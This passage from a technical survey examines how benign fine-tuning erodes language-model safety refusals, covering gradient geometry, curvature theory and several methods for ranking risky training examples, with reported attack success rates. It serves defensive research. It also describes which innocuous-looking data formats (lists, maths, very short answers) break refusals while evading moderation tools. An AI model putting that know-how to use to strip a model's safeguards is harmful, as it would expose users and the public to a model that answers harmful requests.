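They then repaired fine-tuned models by training them on one refusal to a question about bypassing system security checks. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on SAMSum, a collection of chat conversations with summaries, had raised its ASR from 1.5% to 30.9%. Ten epochs on the refusal lowered it to zero and left the summarisation score unchanged at 71.3. Qwen2.5-7B's ASR had risen from 12.1% to 33.9%, and the same repair lowered it to 10.3%.

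This is good evidence that one weight change can restore many different refusals, but weaker evidence that the safety loss has few sensitive directions. A gradient for one example is a sum of terms of the form exᵀ, one per token, so its rank can't exceed the number of tokens. A short example on any subject would therefore give a low-rank gradient, and a fair comparison needs task examples of the same length. Rank also doesn't measure the number of sensitive directions in weight space, because a single gradient is one direction there whatever its rank.

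Refusals also tend to begin with the same few words, which may account for much of the similarity between their gradients. The repaired models kept their scores on ordinary tasks, but those scores don't measure whether the models began refusing harmless questions that sound dangerous.

Springer and colleagues examined the Fisher matrix instead, which bears more directly on sensitivity. They calculated gradients on 100 safe responses and used random projection to compress each module's gradients to 4,096 dimensions. The largest eigenvalues of the resulting matrices, ranked in descending order, dropped steeply in every layer. Some of this drop is automatic because a matrix built from 100 gradients has at most 100 non-zero eigenvalues, so the useful evidence is the steep drop within those first 100.

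### When a negative dot product is informative

Reports of conflict between task and safety gradients should also be checked against chance. *NeuronGuard* (2026) found that the two gradients had a negative dot product in a large fraction of fine-tuning steps. But two unrelated gradients would have a negative dot product about half the time, so there is a real conflict only if the frequency is well above half or the negative cosines are much larger in magnitude than expected by chance.

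The timing of the measurement matters too. Suppose that the aligned model starts at the lowest point of the safety loss, where g_safe is zero. After one step of −η g_task, the safety gradient becomes approximately −η F g_task. If the task gradient has barely changed, its dot product with the new safety gradient is

−η g_taskᵀ F g_task,

which is never positive. Training has moved the model away from the safety optimum, so the safety gradient now opposes that movement. A conflict observed partway through training may therefore be a result of earlier steps. Only a measurement at the aligned weights, before the first step, can test whether the two gradients were opposed from the start.

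A single figure for the whole model can also hide local conflicts. The full dot product is the sum of the dot products in each part of the network, so agreement elsewhere can cancel out opposition in a few parts. *Safety-Utility Conflicts Are Not Global* (2026) measures conflict separately in each attention head, a small unit that moves information between tokens. Its measure is (1 − cosine)/2, which is 0 when the gradients point in the same direction, 0.5 when they are perpendicular and 1 when they are opposite.

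### Testing candidate safety subspaces

If the safety-sensitive directions affected only safety, developers could block movement along them without hindering the new task. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, tested whether this is true of five Llama and Qwen models with one to seven billion weights.

They built candidate safety subspaces from the weight changes made in earlier training. One version subtracted the base model's weights from the aligned model's. The other subtracted the base model's weights from those of a copy of the base model trained only on safe responses. They split each matrix of differences into components and kept the k largest. The resulting projection divides any later update into a part inside the candidate subspace and a part outside it.

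They next fine-tuned the aligned models separately on 20,000 maths problems and on 4,000 harful question-and-answer pairs. Neither update favoured the candidate subspace, since the share of each update's squared length inside it rose in proportion to k, just as it did for randomly chosen subspaces. This projection restricts only one side of each matrix, so the share expected by chance is k divided by the number of rows, rather than the tiny d/n. A quarter of the directions should therefore contain about a quarter of a random update's squared length.

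The behavioural results were less even. Ponkshe and colleagues added back only the part of each update inside the chosen subspace and measured maths accuracy or harmfulness. The table, calculated from their scores, shows how much of the full update's effect remained when they kept a quarter of the directions.

| Model | Maths gain, largest directions | Maths gain, random directions | Added harmfulness, largest directions | Added harmfulness, random directions |
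|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 35% | 17% | 39% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 43% | 21% | 46% | 19% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 27% | 18% | 35% | 4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0% | 14% | 32% | 12% |
| Llama-2-7B | 40% | 30% | 36% | 10% |

Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that the largest alignment directions amplify useful and harmful learning alike, so they reflect general learning more than safety. The results for the two smallest models fit this conclusion well. In the other three, the largest directions gave a clearer advantage to harmful learning than to maths. The maths figures for those three are imprecise, because a change of one percentage point in accuracy shifts the values in the table by 9 to 14 points. Even so, some directions may matter somewhat more for safety than for maths.

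Their second test used a mixture of 80% maths and 20% harmful data. They tried to filter out the harmful learning by removing the candidate subspace from the update. The full update had raised Qwen2.5-3B's maths accuracy from 61% to 73% and its harmfulness score from 1.47 to 1.99. Removing half of the directions undid most of both increases, leaving accuracy at 64% or 65% and harmfulness between 1.57 and 1.69, depending on how they chose the half.

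Both tests measure harmfulness that models learned from harmful examples. In benign fine-tuning, the damage to safety is a side effect of learning a different task, and it might be easier or harder to separate from that task. The experiments therefore provide only indirect evidence about benign fine-tuning.

In a third test, Ponkshe and colleagues measured how much the main output directions of each pair of updates overlapped, from 0 for perpendicular subspaces to 1 for identical ones. If safety had its own subspace, the alignment and harmful updates should have shared it, since one builds refusals and the other removes them. All pairs overlapped more than expected by chance, but the alignment and harmful updates did not have the highest overlap in any layer. The strongest overlap was between the maths and harmful updates for the aligned models, and between the maths and safety updates for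 the models trained only on safe responses.

This is evidence against a separate safety subspace, but it is consistent with the idea that ordinary tasks interfere with safety. A maths update that uses the same directions as safety training could disturb it. The overlap score doesn't show whether it does, because the score ignores signs. An update scores the same whether it strengthens refusals or reverses them. The score also compares only the output directions of each matrix. By the product formula for gradients, two updates with identical output directions have a dot product of zero if they respond to perpendicular inputs.

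Ponkshe and colleagues found similar overlap in activation space. Two sets of harmful prompts sometimes shared no more of their main activation directions with each other than with maths prompts. Harmful and harmless prompts can still be distinguished, because two sets of activations can share most of their main directions and differ reliably along a smaller one. Wei and colleagues trained linear classifiers on the activations of individual attention heads in Llama-2, and for more than half of the heads, the classifier separated harmful from harmless instructions with over 95% accuracy.

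### Concentrated but shared

The evidence for a small number of safety-sensitive directions is compatible with the evidence against a separate safety subspace. The safety loss can be steep along only a few directions, but those directions may also affect performance on other tasks.

In the two-weight example, the task gradient was (−0.5, 3), and the safety loss had a curvature of 100 along the first weight. Freezing that weight would reduce the initial rate of learning by about 3%, because the rate is proportional to the gradient's squared length. If the task gradient were (−3, 0.5) instead, freezing the same weight would reduce the rate by 97%, even though safety is equally concentrated in both cases.

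Safety also overlaps with a model's general abilities because refusing a harmful request relies on them for every step but the last. As Wei and colleagues point out, a model has to understand the request and recognise its harmful intent before it can decline properly. *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?* (2026) makes the same argument and concludes that safety is unlikely to occupy separable subspaces or regions that researchers can identify consistently.

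This may explain why Wei and colleagues could destroy refusals by deleting a few weights but couldn't protect them by freezing many more. A refusal fails if any one step breaks, so deleting the part specific to safety is enough to stop it. Protecting refusals requires keeping every step intact, including those that fine-tuning changes to learn the new task.

First-order overlap is therefore plausible for ordinary tasks, but its size and sign at the aligned weights remain uncertain. A dataset's gradient is the average of its examples' gradients, so its dot product with g_safe is the average of theirs. Training on some maths problems may weaken refusals while training on others strengthens them, and a small subset could account for most of the initial damage. Gradient matching is meant to find that subset before training begins by ranking examples by the direction of their gradients.

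## Which harmless examples do the most damage

In *What is in Your Safe Data?* (2024), He, Xia and Henderson introduced gradient matching and a simpler method, representation matching. Both rank harmless examples by how much they are likely to weaken refusals. A reliable ranking would let people who screen fine-tuning data remove or offset a few risky examples instead of rejecting a whole dataset. To test a ranking, researchers fine-tune copies of a model on high-ranked, random and low-ranked examples and compare the resulting ASRs.

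### Comparing examples with harmful data

He and colleagues removed examples with harmful or safety-related wording from the Alpaca and Dolly datasets. They then compared the remaining examples, in two ways, with ten requests for help with illegal activities, each paired with a harmful answer. Representation matching compares the model's final hidden state (the numbers its last layer computes) at the end of each answer. Gradient matching compares the directions in which training on each example would move the weights, and it also uses safe responses to the same ten requests.

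Let g(z) be the gradient of example z's loss over the first ten tokens of its answer, rescaled so that its length doesn't matter. Let g_harm and g_safe be the average gradients for the harmful and safe responses. The score is

score(z) = g(z) · g_harm − g(z) · g_safe.

A small training step on z lowers the loss on the harmful answers in proportion to the first term and the loss on the safe responses in proportion to the second. Each loss is a negative log-probability, so the harmful loss minus the safe loss is the log-odds of a safe response over a harmful one. Apart from the rescaling, the score measures how much one step on z lowers those log-odds.

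The second term matters because an example can make both the harmful and the safe response more likely. If the two dot products are 0.05 and 0.06, the first alone makes the example look risky, but training on it slightly favours refusing. When the researchers left out the safe responses, the ranking failed. The 100 lowest-ranked Alpaca examples gave an ASR of 53.1%, against 46.6% for the 100 highest-ranked. For Dolly, the figures were 47.9% and 4.9%.

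They tested the full method by training every weight of Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 examples for five epochs, and repeated each experiment five times. GPT-3.5 rated the answers to AdvBench, and only the most harmful rating counted as a successful attack. The attack success rate before training was zero.

| Data | Ranking method | ASR, lowest 100 | ASR, random 100 | ASR, highest 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
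| Alpaca | Gradient | 3.8% | 13.0% | 66.5% |
| Alpaca | Representation | not reported | 13.0% | 71.0% |
| Dolly | Gradient | 17.5% | 8.2% | 53.3% |
| Dolly | Representation | not reported | 8.2% | 31.8% |
| GSM8K | Gradient | 19.4% | 41.0% | 53.4% |
| GSM8K | Representation | 47.3% | 41.0% | 18.3% |

Fine-tuning on the highest-ranked Alpaca examples did about as much damage as fine-tuning on 100 openly harmful ones, which gave an attack success rate of 65.8%. It also did more damage than one epoch on all of Alpaca (34.6%), although that run used a larger batch size.

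Representation matching ranked the maths problems backwards. This is less surprising because gradient overlap depends partly on error signals, which hidden states don't contain. Gradient matching did better, but its lowest-ranked Dolly examples did more damage on average than random ones. Those results varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of 12 points for the lowest-ranked set and 5 for the random sets.

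Choosing safer examples may also reduce what the model learns. Maths accuracy was 18.4% before training, 21.0% after training on random GSM8K problems and 19.2% after training on the lowest-ranked ones. He and colleagues describe the last two results as similar, but the gain was 0.8 points instead of 2.6. With standard deviations of about 1.5 points, the experiment can't rule out a real loss in learning.

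Some of the risk lies in the data, not only in the model. The researchers fine-tuned other models on the Alpaca examples that representation matching had selected using Llama-2-7B-Chat. The attack success rate (ASR) was 57.0% for Llama-3-8B, compared with 25.9% after fine-tuning on random examples, and 49.3% for Gemma-7B, compared with 34.2%.

### Lists, maths and very short answers

Lists and maths problems are over-represented among the high-ranked examples. Under representation matching, all of the top Alpaca examples had answers in list form. Under gradient matching, 45 of the top 100 were requests for lists. When the researchers compared examples with hateful requests instead of illegal ones, 32 of the top 100 were maths problems or unit conversions.

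Random examples in these formats were also riskier than average. Training on 100 random Alpaca lists gave an ASR of 39.4%, and 100 random maths examples gave 56.3%, compared with 13.0% for Alpaca in general. Lists might differ from other examples in subject as well as format, so the team also rewrote the answers to 100 random examples as lists, which raised the ASR to 55.5%. This is the best evidence that format matters, because the questions and the substance of the answers stayed the same.

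A likely reason is that refusals depend heavily on their opening words. Training on many answers that open with a number may teach the model to open that way even when the request is harmful.

Very short answers may weaken refusals for the same reason. In *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety*, Guan, Hu and colleagues (2025) found such answers while looking for outliers. They ranked examples by self-influence, the squared length of an example's gradient, which estimates how much one training step on the example would lower its own loss. This method needs no harmful examples for comparison, unlike gradient matching.

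More than 90% of the highest-ranked examples had unusually short answers. Models trained on very short answers replied to harmful requests in a few words and did worse on general tests. The researchers therefore adjusted the ranking for answer length. They then fully fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 examples at a time and scored its harmfulness from 1 to 5 using Qi and colleagues' test. The model scored 1.18 before training.

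| Training data | Harmfulness score, Alpaca | Harmfulness score, Dolly |
|---|---|---|
| 100 random examples | 1.13 | 1.21 |
| Whole dataset | 1.38 | 1.61 |
| Top 100 by gradient matching | 3.52 | 3.40 |
| Top 100 by length-adjusted self-influence | 3.47 | 3.71 |

In this experiment, random examples did almost no harm, so the choice of examples explains nearly all of the damage.

Common moderation tools are a poor defence. Google's Perspective API and OpenAI's moderation service gave the selected examples much lower toxicity scores than openly harmful data and flagged them far less often. Adding safety examples to the training data worked better, and as few as five lowered the harmfulness score. Increasing the number of explicit refusals kept improving safety, but increasing the number of safe but neutral answers sometimes made it slightly worse.

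### Filtering by gradient size

Bach and colleagues instead used gradient size to decide which examples to leave out. In the experiment in which they trained two models on 3,000 random Dolly examples, they also tried training on the 3,000 examples with the largest gradients and the 3,000 with gradients closest to the median.

| Model | ASR before | Median gradients | Random | Largest gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
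| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.1% | 5.8% | 12.7% | 18.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.2% | 4.9% | 9.8% | 15.1% |

The order is the same for both models. To see what gradient size reflected, the team sorted 10,000 Dolly examples by gradient size into three groups. Answers in the group with the largest gradients averaged 11.5 tokens, compared with 201.7 in the group with the smallest, and its gradients were about 12 times as large.

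Part of that difference arises because training usually averages the loss over an answer's tokens. If the gradients of separate tokens pointed in unrelated directions, the length of their average would shrink with the square root of the number of tokens. That would make the gradients of the short answers about four times as long as those of the long ones. The rest must have other causes. One is probably that the short answers were harder for the model to predict, with a loss per token of 5.23, compared with 1.67 for the long ones. Bach and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch in format, since the aligned model would have written at length where the training data has a word or two.

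The short answers may also have made the ASR for the largest gradients too high. The team judged responses with Llama Guard, and Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that it marks many meaningless one-word replies as unsafe.

They then tested the filter in their longer LoRA experiment, which used four datasets and also included Qwen3-4B. At each step, the filter kept the 20% of the batch whose gradients were closest to the median. The ASR is an average over the stages of training.

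| Model | All data | Random selection | Median gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.7% | 31.1% | 10.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.2% | 31.9% | 18.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 16.6% | 11.8% | 6.0% |

Random selection is the fairer comparison because training on less data also limits how far the weights move. Random selection alone produces nearly half of the improvement for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B, but only about a fifth for Qwen2.5-7B, so choosing the right examples still helped all three models.

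Keeping the examples with the smallest gradients was safer still, with ASRs of 8.4%, 13.3% and 3.0%, but it lowered average task performance by 0.8 to 1.9 points compared with the median filter. The median filter increases training time by about 50% because it computes a separate gradient for each candidate example.

Bach and colleagues also tried gradient clipping, which caps the size of a gradient without removing any examples. The best setting lowered Qwen2.5-7B's ASR only from 36.7% to 31.2%. They conclude that the choice of examples matters more than the size of their gradients. The experiment is weaker evidence for this than it appears, because they trained with AdamW. AdamW divides each update by a running estimate of recent gradient sizes, so shrinking all the gradients by a similar factor barely changes the updates.

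### Similarity to the safety training data

The damage may also depend on the examples that taught the model to refuse. Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, tested whether refusals survive better when those examples differ from the later fine-tuning data. Companies rarely publish their safety training data, so the team aligned the base versions of Llama-2 themselves, using 52,000 ordinary conversations mixed with safe responses to harmful prompts.

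For each later task, the researchers chose three sets of safety examples: the 1,000 or 5,000 with hidden states most similar to the task data, the same number of least similar ones, and a random set. The table shows the share of unsafe responses after fine-tuning on two harmless tasks, Alpaca and the SAMSum conversation summaries.

| Model and task | Safety examples | Most similar | Random | Least similar |
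|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, Alpaca | 1,000 | 48.3% | 56.3% | 45.3% |
| 7B, Alpaca | 5,000 | 44.7% | 41.3% | 39.7% |
| 7B, SAMSum | 1,000 | 55.0% | 48.7% | 47.7% |
| 7B, SAMSum | 5,000 | 39.0% | 36.7% | 35.7% |
| 13B, Alpaca | 1,000 | 56.0% | 59.3% | 50.3% |
| 13B, Alpaca | 5,000 | 52.8% | 53.3% | 48.7% |
| 13B, SAMSum | 1,000 | 85.7% | 80.0% | 77.0% |
| 13B, SAMSum | 5,000 | 80.3% | 76.3% | 70.0% |

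The least similar safety examples gave the best result in every row, 3 to 10 points better than the most similar ones. Several of these gaps are small for a test with a few hundred prompts, but their consistency suggests a real effect. Similarity doesn't predict the whole order, though, because random safety examples did worse than the most similar ones in three of the four Alpaca rows.

The amount of safety data mattered more. With all 7,774 safety examples, the unsafe share after fine-tuning was 32.3% on Alpaca and 29.7% on SAMSum for the smaller model, and 38.0% and 53.3% for the larger one. Each figure is lower than all the table's results for the same model and task.

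Hsiung and colleagues argue that a model overfits to safety data that covers too narrow a range, which makes its refusals easier to break. Another explanation is gradient overlap, which increases when the fine-tuning inputs resemble the safety data. Fine-tuning then changes more of what the refusals depend on, which can strengthen or weaken them.

Most people who fine-tune a model can't use this measure because they don't have the safety data, but a company that offers fine-tuning can. The researchers suggest that such a company keep several aligned models and fine-tune the one whose safety data is least similar to the customer's data.

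### Ranking a whole dataset

A method that finds the 100 riskiest examples may not rank the thousands of others well. In *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) developed a score for ranking all the examples, called SQSD (Sample-Level Quantification of Safety Degradation). They make two altered copies of the model, training one to be safer and the other on harmful answers. Subtracting the original weights from each copy's weights gives a safety direction and a danger direction. An example's score is how far one training step on it moves the weights along the danger direction, minus how far it moves them along the safety direction. The researchers rescale the step within each part of the network so that short answers don't dominate.

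To a first approximation, training on an example moves the model toward whichever copy gives that example the lower loss. An example therefore scores highly if the harmful copy is more likely than the safe copy to write its answer.

The team used several methods to rank the examples in Alpaca and Dolly by risk, and took five sets of 1,000 examples from each ranking, spaced from highest to lowest risk. They fine-tuned three models on each set with LoRA. The table averages their results over the six combinations of model and dataset. One alternative ranking method used an existing reward model, which rates the safety of an example's text without using gradients.

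| Ranking method | ASR gap between highest and lowest sets | All five sets in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| SQSD, harmful data from BeaverTails | 55.3 points | 5 of 6 |
| SQSD, harmful data from Aegis | 44.5 points | 5 of 6 |
| Reward model | 43.8 points | 1 of 6 |
| Gradient matching | 6.7 points | 1 of 6 |
| Length-adjusted self-influence | 6.5 points | 0 of 6 |
| Representation matching | 0.6 points | 0 of 6 |

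A random ranking has a 1 in 120 chance of putting five sets in the right order, so SQSD's success is very unlikely to be luck. The older methods' poor results show that they are unreliable for ranking thousands of examples, but don't contradict the earlier experiments, which used full fine-tuning and only the top 100 examples.

The reward model separated the extreme sets almost as well as SQSD did with the Aegis data. Some of the risk may therefore be visible in the text of supposedly harmless examples, even when moderation tools don't flag it. A reward model could be an easy first check when screening data, although it usually failed to order the middle sets. SQSD needs more preparation, and its results depend on which harmful data defines the danger direction.

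A small model can also score examples for a larger one. Wang and colleagues ranked examples with Qwen3-8B and used the ranking to train the 14-billion-weight and 32-billion-weight versions. In both, the order of risk across all five sets matched the ranking. The ranking also transferred to Llama-3.1-8B, but even the lowest-risk set left that model with an ASR of 28.0%.

### Data choice and generic drift

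If a few risky examples caused most of the damage, avoiding them should preserve refusals. Guo and colleagues tested this on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and on two versions of it that they had given extra safety training. They fully fine-tuned each model on 100 Alpaca examples, chosen either at random or as the least risky under one of two gradient-based rankings. One ranking compared each example's gradient with that of harmful data, and the other used Guan and colleagues' length-adjusted self-influence.

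| Starting model | ASR before | Random 100 | Least similar to harmful gradient | Lowest self-influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 6.2% | 76.2% | 52.7% | 66.7% |
| With 256 extra safety examples | 0% | 83.0% | 54.2% | 61.8% |
| With about 10,000 extra safety examples | 0% | 63.4% | 54.6% | 70.6% |

The low-ranked sets still did severe damage, with ASRs of about 53% to 71%, compared with 63% to 83% for random sets. In one of the six comparisons, the low-ranked set did more damage than the random one. Guo and colleagues conclude that conflicting gradients affect how much safety a model loses, but that generic drift, the movement of the weights under any fine-tuning, is enough to break refusals. They say high-conflict sets did comparable damage but give no ASRs for them.

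When models were fine-tuned on examples chosen for low similarity to the harmful gradient, their attack success rate rose 65% to 86% as much as it did with random examples. With examples chosen for low self-influence, it rose 74% to 111% as much. Taken at face value, avoiding the riskier examples prevented at most about a third of the increase.

That probably understates what a better ranking could do. Guo and colleagues describe their first method as comparing examples only with harmful answers, leaving out the safe responses. He and colleagues had already found that this version ranks Alpaca badly. Fine-tuning on their lowest-ranked examples gave an ASR of 53.1% when the ranking left out safe responses and 3.8% when it included them, although on a different model. Repeating the Llama-3.1 experiment with a ranking that uses both kinds of response would test the drift explanation much better.

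The training was also unusually destructive. Fine-tuning the released model on 100 random Alpaca examples lowered its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 68.6% to 55.0%. Drift did much less damage to this model when Guo and colleagues used LoRA instead. The MMLU score was 68.2%, and the ASR ended at 2.4%, below its starting value. For the two versions with extra safety training, LoRA gave ASRs of 24.5% and 11.0%.

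The share of the damage that comes from data choice rather than drift therefore varies between experiments. For full fine-tuning of Llama-3.1, the best available estimate is that drift causes about two-thirds or more of the damage from ordinary data, though this is uncertain because the ranking was weak. For Llama-2, data choice can account for nearly all of the damage. In Wang and colleagues' LoRA experiments, fine-tuning Llama-2 on Dolly examples from the top of the SQSD ranking led to an attack success rate of 45.3%, compared with 0.4% for examples from the bottom. A ranking can help people decide which examples to inspect or remove, but they still need to test the finished model because a low-risk score doesn't guarantee a safe result.

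A ranking can also fail because an example's effect changes as the weights move. He and colleagues found that the gradients of random examples had an average cosine of about −0.04 with the harmful gradient, so the first training step should have made harmful answers slightly less likely. Yet fine-tuning on random Alpaca examples raised the ASR from zero to 13.0%. This doesn't prove that the examples' effect changed during training, because the first step might have reduced the probability of refusals by more than that of harmful answers.

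Wang and colleagues' measurements during training support the same conclusion. When Qwen3-8B was trained on 5,000 Dolly examples, its weights first moved quickly along the danger direction, but its safety score fell only from about 5 to 4. The score then dropped below 1 even though the movement had slowed. The weights used to compute SQSD also mattered. In one test, using weights where safety was less sensitive to movement along the two directions cut the gap between the highest and lowest sets from 68.7 to 37.3 points. A gradient computed before training gives only the initial direction of the weights' path, which the curvature of the task loss can later change.

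## How curvature turns training toward safety-sensitive directions

A task gradient that is perpendicular to every safety-sensitive direction when fine-tuning begins may not stay perpendicular, because each step changes the weights and the gradient at the new weights can point in a different direction. In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, Springer and colleagues argue that the curvature of the task loss can steer training into the sensitive directions even if the first step avoids them completely, and that the safety loss then grows with the fourth power of training time.

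### How a training path bends

Suppose a model has two weights, w and s, both starting at zero. The task loss is ½(w − 1)² + κws and the safety loss is ½λs², with κ = 0.5 and λ = 100. Learning the task mostly means moving w toward 1. Safety depends only on s, so s is the only safety-sensitive direction.

The task loss has a slope of (w − 1) + κs along w and a slope of κw along s. At the start these are −1 and 0, so the first step of gradient descent, with a learning rate of 0.01, moves w to 0.01 and leaves s at zero. The slope along s is now 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005, so the second step moves s to −0.00005. As w grows, the slope along s gets steeper and s moves faster.

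The term κws causes the turn because it makes the most useful change to one weight depend on the value of the other. Neural networks have many such terms because each layer multiplies the output of the one before. LoRA, which adds the matrix product BA to the weights, is an especially clear example. B usually starts at zero, which makes the gradient for A zero, so A starts to change only after B has.

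Springer and colleagues work out the speed of the turn for gradient flow, an idealised form of training with infinitely small steps. Time t corresponds to the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate, so ten steps at 0.01 give t = 0.1. Let g_task and H_task be the gradient and Hessian of the task loss at the aligned weights. The weights start with velocity −g_task. As they move, the gradient changes at a rate of H_task times the velocity, so the path has an initial acceleration of H_task g_task. The displacement after time t is therefore

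D(t) = −t g_task + ½t² H_task g_task, with an error of order t³.

In the example, g_task = (−1, 0) and H_task g_task = (−1, −0.5). The sensitive weight s first changes at second order in t, so s ≈ −κt²/2 = −0.25t². The safety loss is then about ½ × 100 × (0.25t²)² = 3.125t⁴, which rises sixteenfold from about 0.0003 at t = 0.1 to 0.005 at t = 0.2. Solving for the exact path gives 0.00029 and 0.0044, so the formula is already slightly too high at t = 0.2. If the initial gradient had pointed along s, doubling the time would have multiplied the loss by only about four.

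### The Alignment Instability Condition

Springer and colleagues turn this mechanism into a formal condition with three parts. Let F be the safety Fisher matrix at the aligned weights, and let P be the projection that keeps only the part of a displacement lying along F's d leading eigenvectors. The Alignment Instability Condition holds when:

1. Safety is sensitive in only a few directions. Each of the d largest eigenvalues of F is at least λ, and all the others add up to no more than a small number ε.
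2. The task gradient starts out almost perpendicular to those directions, so that ‖P g_task‖ ≤ ε.
3. The curvature of the task loss bends the path toward them, so that ‖F^½ P H_task g_task‖ ≥ γ for some positive γ.

The third part defines γ, the strength of the curvature coupling, as the size of the path's initial acceleration along the sensitive directions, with each direction weighted by the square root of its curvature in F. So γ is large when the path bends strongly toward the sensitive directions and safety changes sharply along them. In the example, ε is zero and γ = √100 × 0.5 = 5.

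### The fourth-power law

The law combines two theorems. One concerns the path. Applying F^½P to the expansion of D(t) gives

‖F^½ P D(t)‖ ≥ ½γt² − ε√λ_max t − (an error of order t³),

where λ_max is the largest eigenvalue of F. The middle term allows for whatever overlap the first gradient had with the sensitive directions. If that overlap is small enough, the weights drift into those directions in proportion to t².

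The other theorem gives the cost of the drift:

safety loss ≥ ½‖F^½ P D‖² − (an error of order ‖D‖³).

It follows from the quadratic approximation, because F has no negative eigenvalues and movement in the remaining directions can't cancel the increase in loss. Putting ½γt² into this formula gives ½(½γt²)² = γ²t⁴/8. In the example that is 25t⁴/8, the same 3.125t⁴ as before.

In the paper, the law has an extra factor of λ, so the safety loss grows at least in proportion to λγ²t⁴. This factor would be right if γ measured the acceleration without the weighting by F^½. But the weighted γ already includes the sharpness of the safety loss, so multiplying by λ counts it twice. In the example, this would make the loss a hundred times too large.

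A fourth power rises very slowly at first and then steeply. Springer and colleagues suggest that this is why refusals can survive several steps of training and then collapse. They may be right, but sudden collapses are weak evidence, because pass-or-fail scoring can also produce them. To distinguish a fourth power from a square, researchers would have to measure the safety loss itself at successive steps and plot it against time with both axes on logarithmic scales. The slope would be near 4 for curvature coupling and near 2 for first-order overlap.

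Even then, the fourth-power growth might be hard to see. Suppose the task loss in the example also had a slight initial slope of 0.01 along s. Then s ≈ −0.01t − 0.25t², and the first term is larger until t = 0.04. The safety loss would grow at first with the square of time and approach a fourth power only later. A little safety curvature along w would have a similar effect. In a real model, the fourth-power law could therefore apply only in a middle stretch of training, after the bending outweighs the initial overlap but before the expansion stops being accurate.

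### Why the damage is not inevitable

Springer and colleagues call degradation under their condition "structurally inevitable". Their proof doesn't support so strong a word.

The error term in the second theorem can be larger than the t⁴ growth that the law predicts. The displacement D grows in proportion to t, so an error of order ‖D‖³ is of order t³, which is larger than t⁴ when t is small. Unless something else keeps the error small, the lower bound can be negative and therefore guarantee nothing.

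A small change to the example shows that this gap matters. Suppose the safety loss is ½λ(s + 0.25w²)² instead. Its slope and curvature at the starting point are the same as before, so all three parts of the condition still hold and γ is still 5. But the floor of the safety valley, where the loss is zero, is now the curve s = −0.25w². The training path bends in almost the same way as this curve, so it stays close to the floor. At t = 0.2 the safety loss is only 0.00006 instead of 0.0044, and at first it grows with the sixth power of time. If the valley curved the other way, the loss at t = 0.2 would be about 0.016. The three parts of the condition describe the safety loss only at the start, so they are the same in all these cases.

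An appendix to the paper considers sensitive directions that turn during training. In that case the law requires γ to be larger than a constant ρ, which limits how much the turning can offset the drift. But the appendix's own inequality guarantees drift only if γ is larger than 2ρ. In the modified example ρ is 10, so the inequality does not guarantee drift. The main text nevertheless describes turning as affecting only constant factors and minor corrections.

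Researchers don't know how much the sensitive directions turn in real models, but safety curvature does change during fine-tuning. Guo and colleagues measured it before and after training on 100 harmless examples and found that it had increased in some late layers, but not evenly across the network.

The law also holds only if the aligned model starts at a minimum of the safety loss. Springer and colleagues offer a weaker assumption than their idealised one, but it must hold for every small displacement, so it still rules out any slope. If the original safety loss had a slope of 0.2 along s, the loss would fall at first, because s moves in the negative direction. It would be about 0.0002 below its starting value at t = 0.1 and 0.0025 above it at t = 0.2. A model that is poor at refusing to begin with could improve for longer, as the four-billion-weight Qwen model did in Vishnubhotla and colleagues'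 experiments.

Finally, the theorem shows only that the drift occurs for some unspecified period after training starts, which might be shorter than a single step of real training. It also doesn't show how many tasks meet the condition.

The argument does establish the narrower point that a task gradient perpendicular to the sensitive directions at the start doesn't guarantee that training will avoid them. Removing the overlap once and then letting training run doesn't guarantee it either. Whether removing the overlap repeatedly would solve the problem is a separate question.

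### Measuring overlap after training

Springer and colleagues tested parts of the theory experimentally. They found that the eigenvalues of the safety Fisher matrix drop steeply, which supports the first part of the condition, though their small sample of responses limits how much this result can show.

They also give a theoretical reason to expect few sensitive directions. If the error signals reaching a d × d weight matrix lie in a space of r dimensions, the matrix's Fisher matrix has rank at most r × d. For d = 2,048 and r = 10, this is at most 20,480 directions out of about 4.2 million, which is a small share but still a large number.

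Guo and colleagues found that a few directions account for a larger share of the curvature for safety than for ordinary tasks. A property common to all behaviour can't explain this difference, though it could explain a steep drop in the safety spectrum alone.

To test whether fine-tuning moves into these directions, Springer and colleagues defined an Overlap Score. For each module (each separate weight matrix), they took the total weight change from fine-tuning and compressed it with the same random projection that they had used for the Fisher matrix. If v is the compressed change, then

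Overlap Score = vᵀFv.

A module's score is twice the quadratic estimate of how much that module's change raises the safety loss. The score for each block of the network is the average of its modules' scores.

They fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B and LLaMA-3.2-3B on seven datasets. Three were harmless: SAMSum's conversation summaries, 100 random Alpaca examples and 100 GSM8K maths problems. Another three, which they called "seemingly benign", were the 100 Alpaca examples that gradient matching had ranked as riskiest for Llama-2, a set of risky financial advice and a set of bad medical advice. The seventh contained 100 openly harmful examples. The table gives the harmfulness scores, from 1 to 5.

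| Training data | Qwen3, full | Qwen3, LoRA | LLaMA-3.2, full | LLaMA-3.2, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| SAMSum | 2.15 | 2.07 | 1.77 | 1.10 |
| Alpaca, random | 2.92 | 2.68 | 1.76 | 1.31 |
| GSM8K | 3.42 | 3.63 | 1.38 | 1.10 |
| Alpaca, riskiest | 3.68 | 3.15 | 3.70 | 1.18 |
| Risky financial advice | 3.78 | 3.94 | 3.82 | 4.71 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.86 | 3.92 | 3.65 | 2.46 |
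| Openly harmful | 3.98 | 4.55 | 4.51 | 4.89 |

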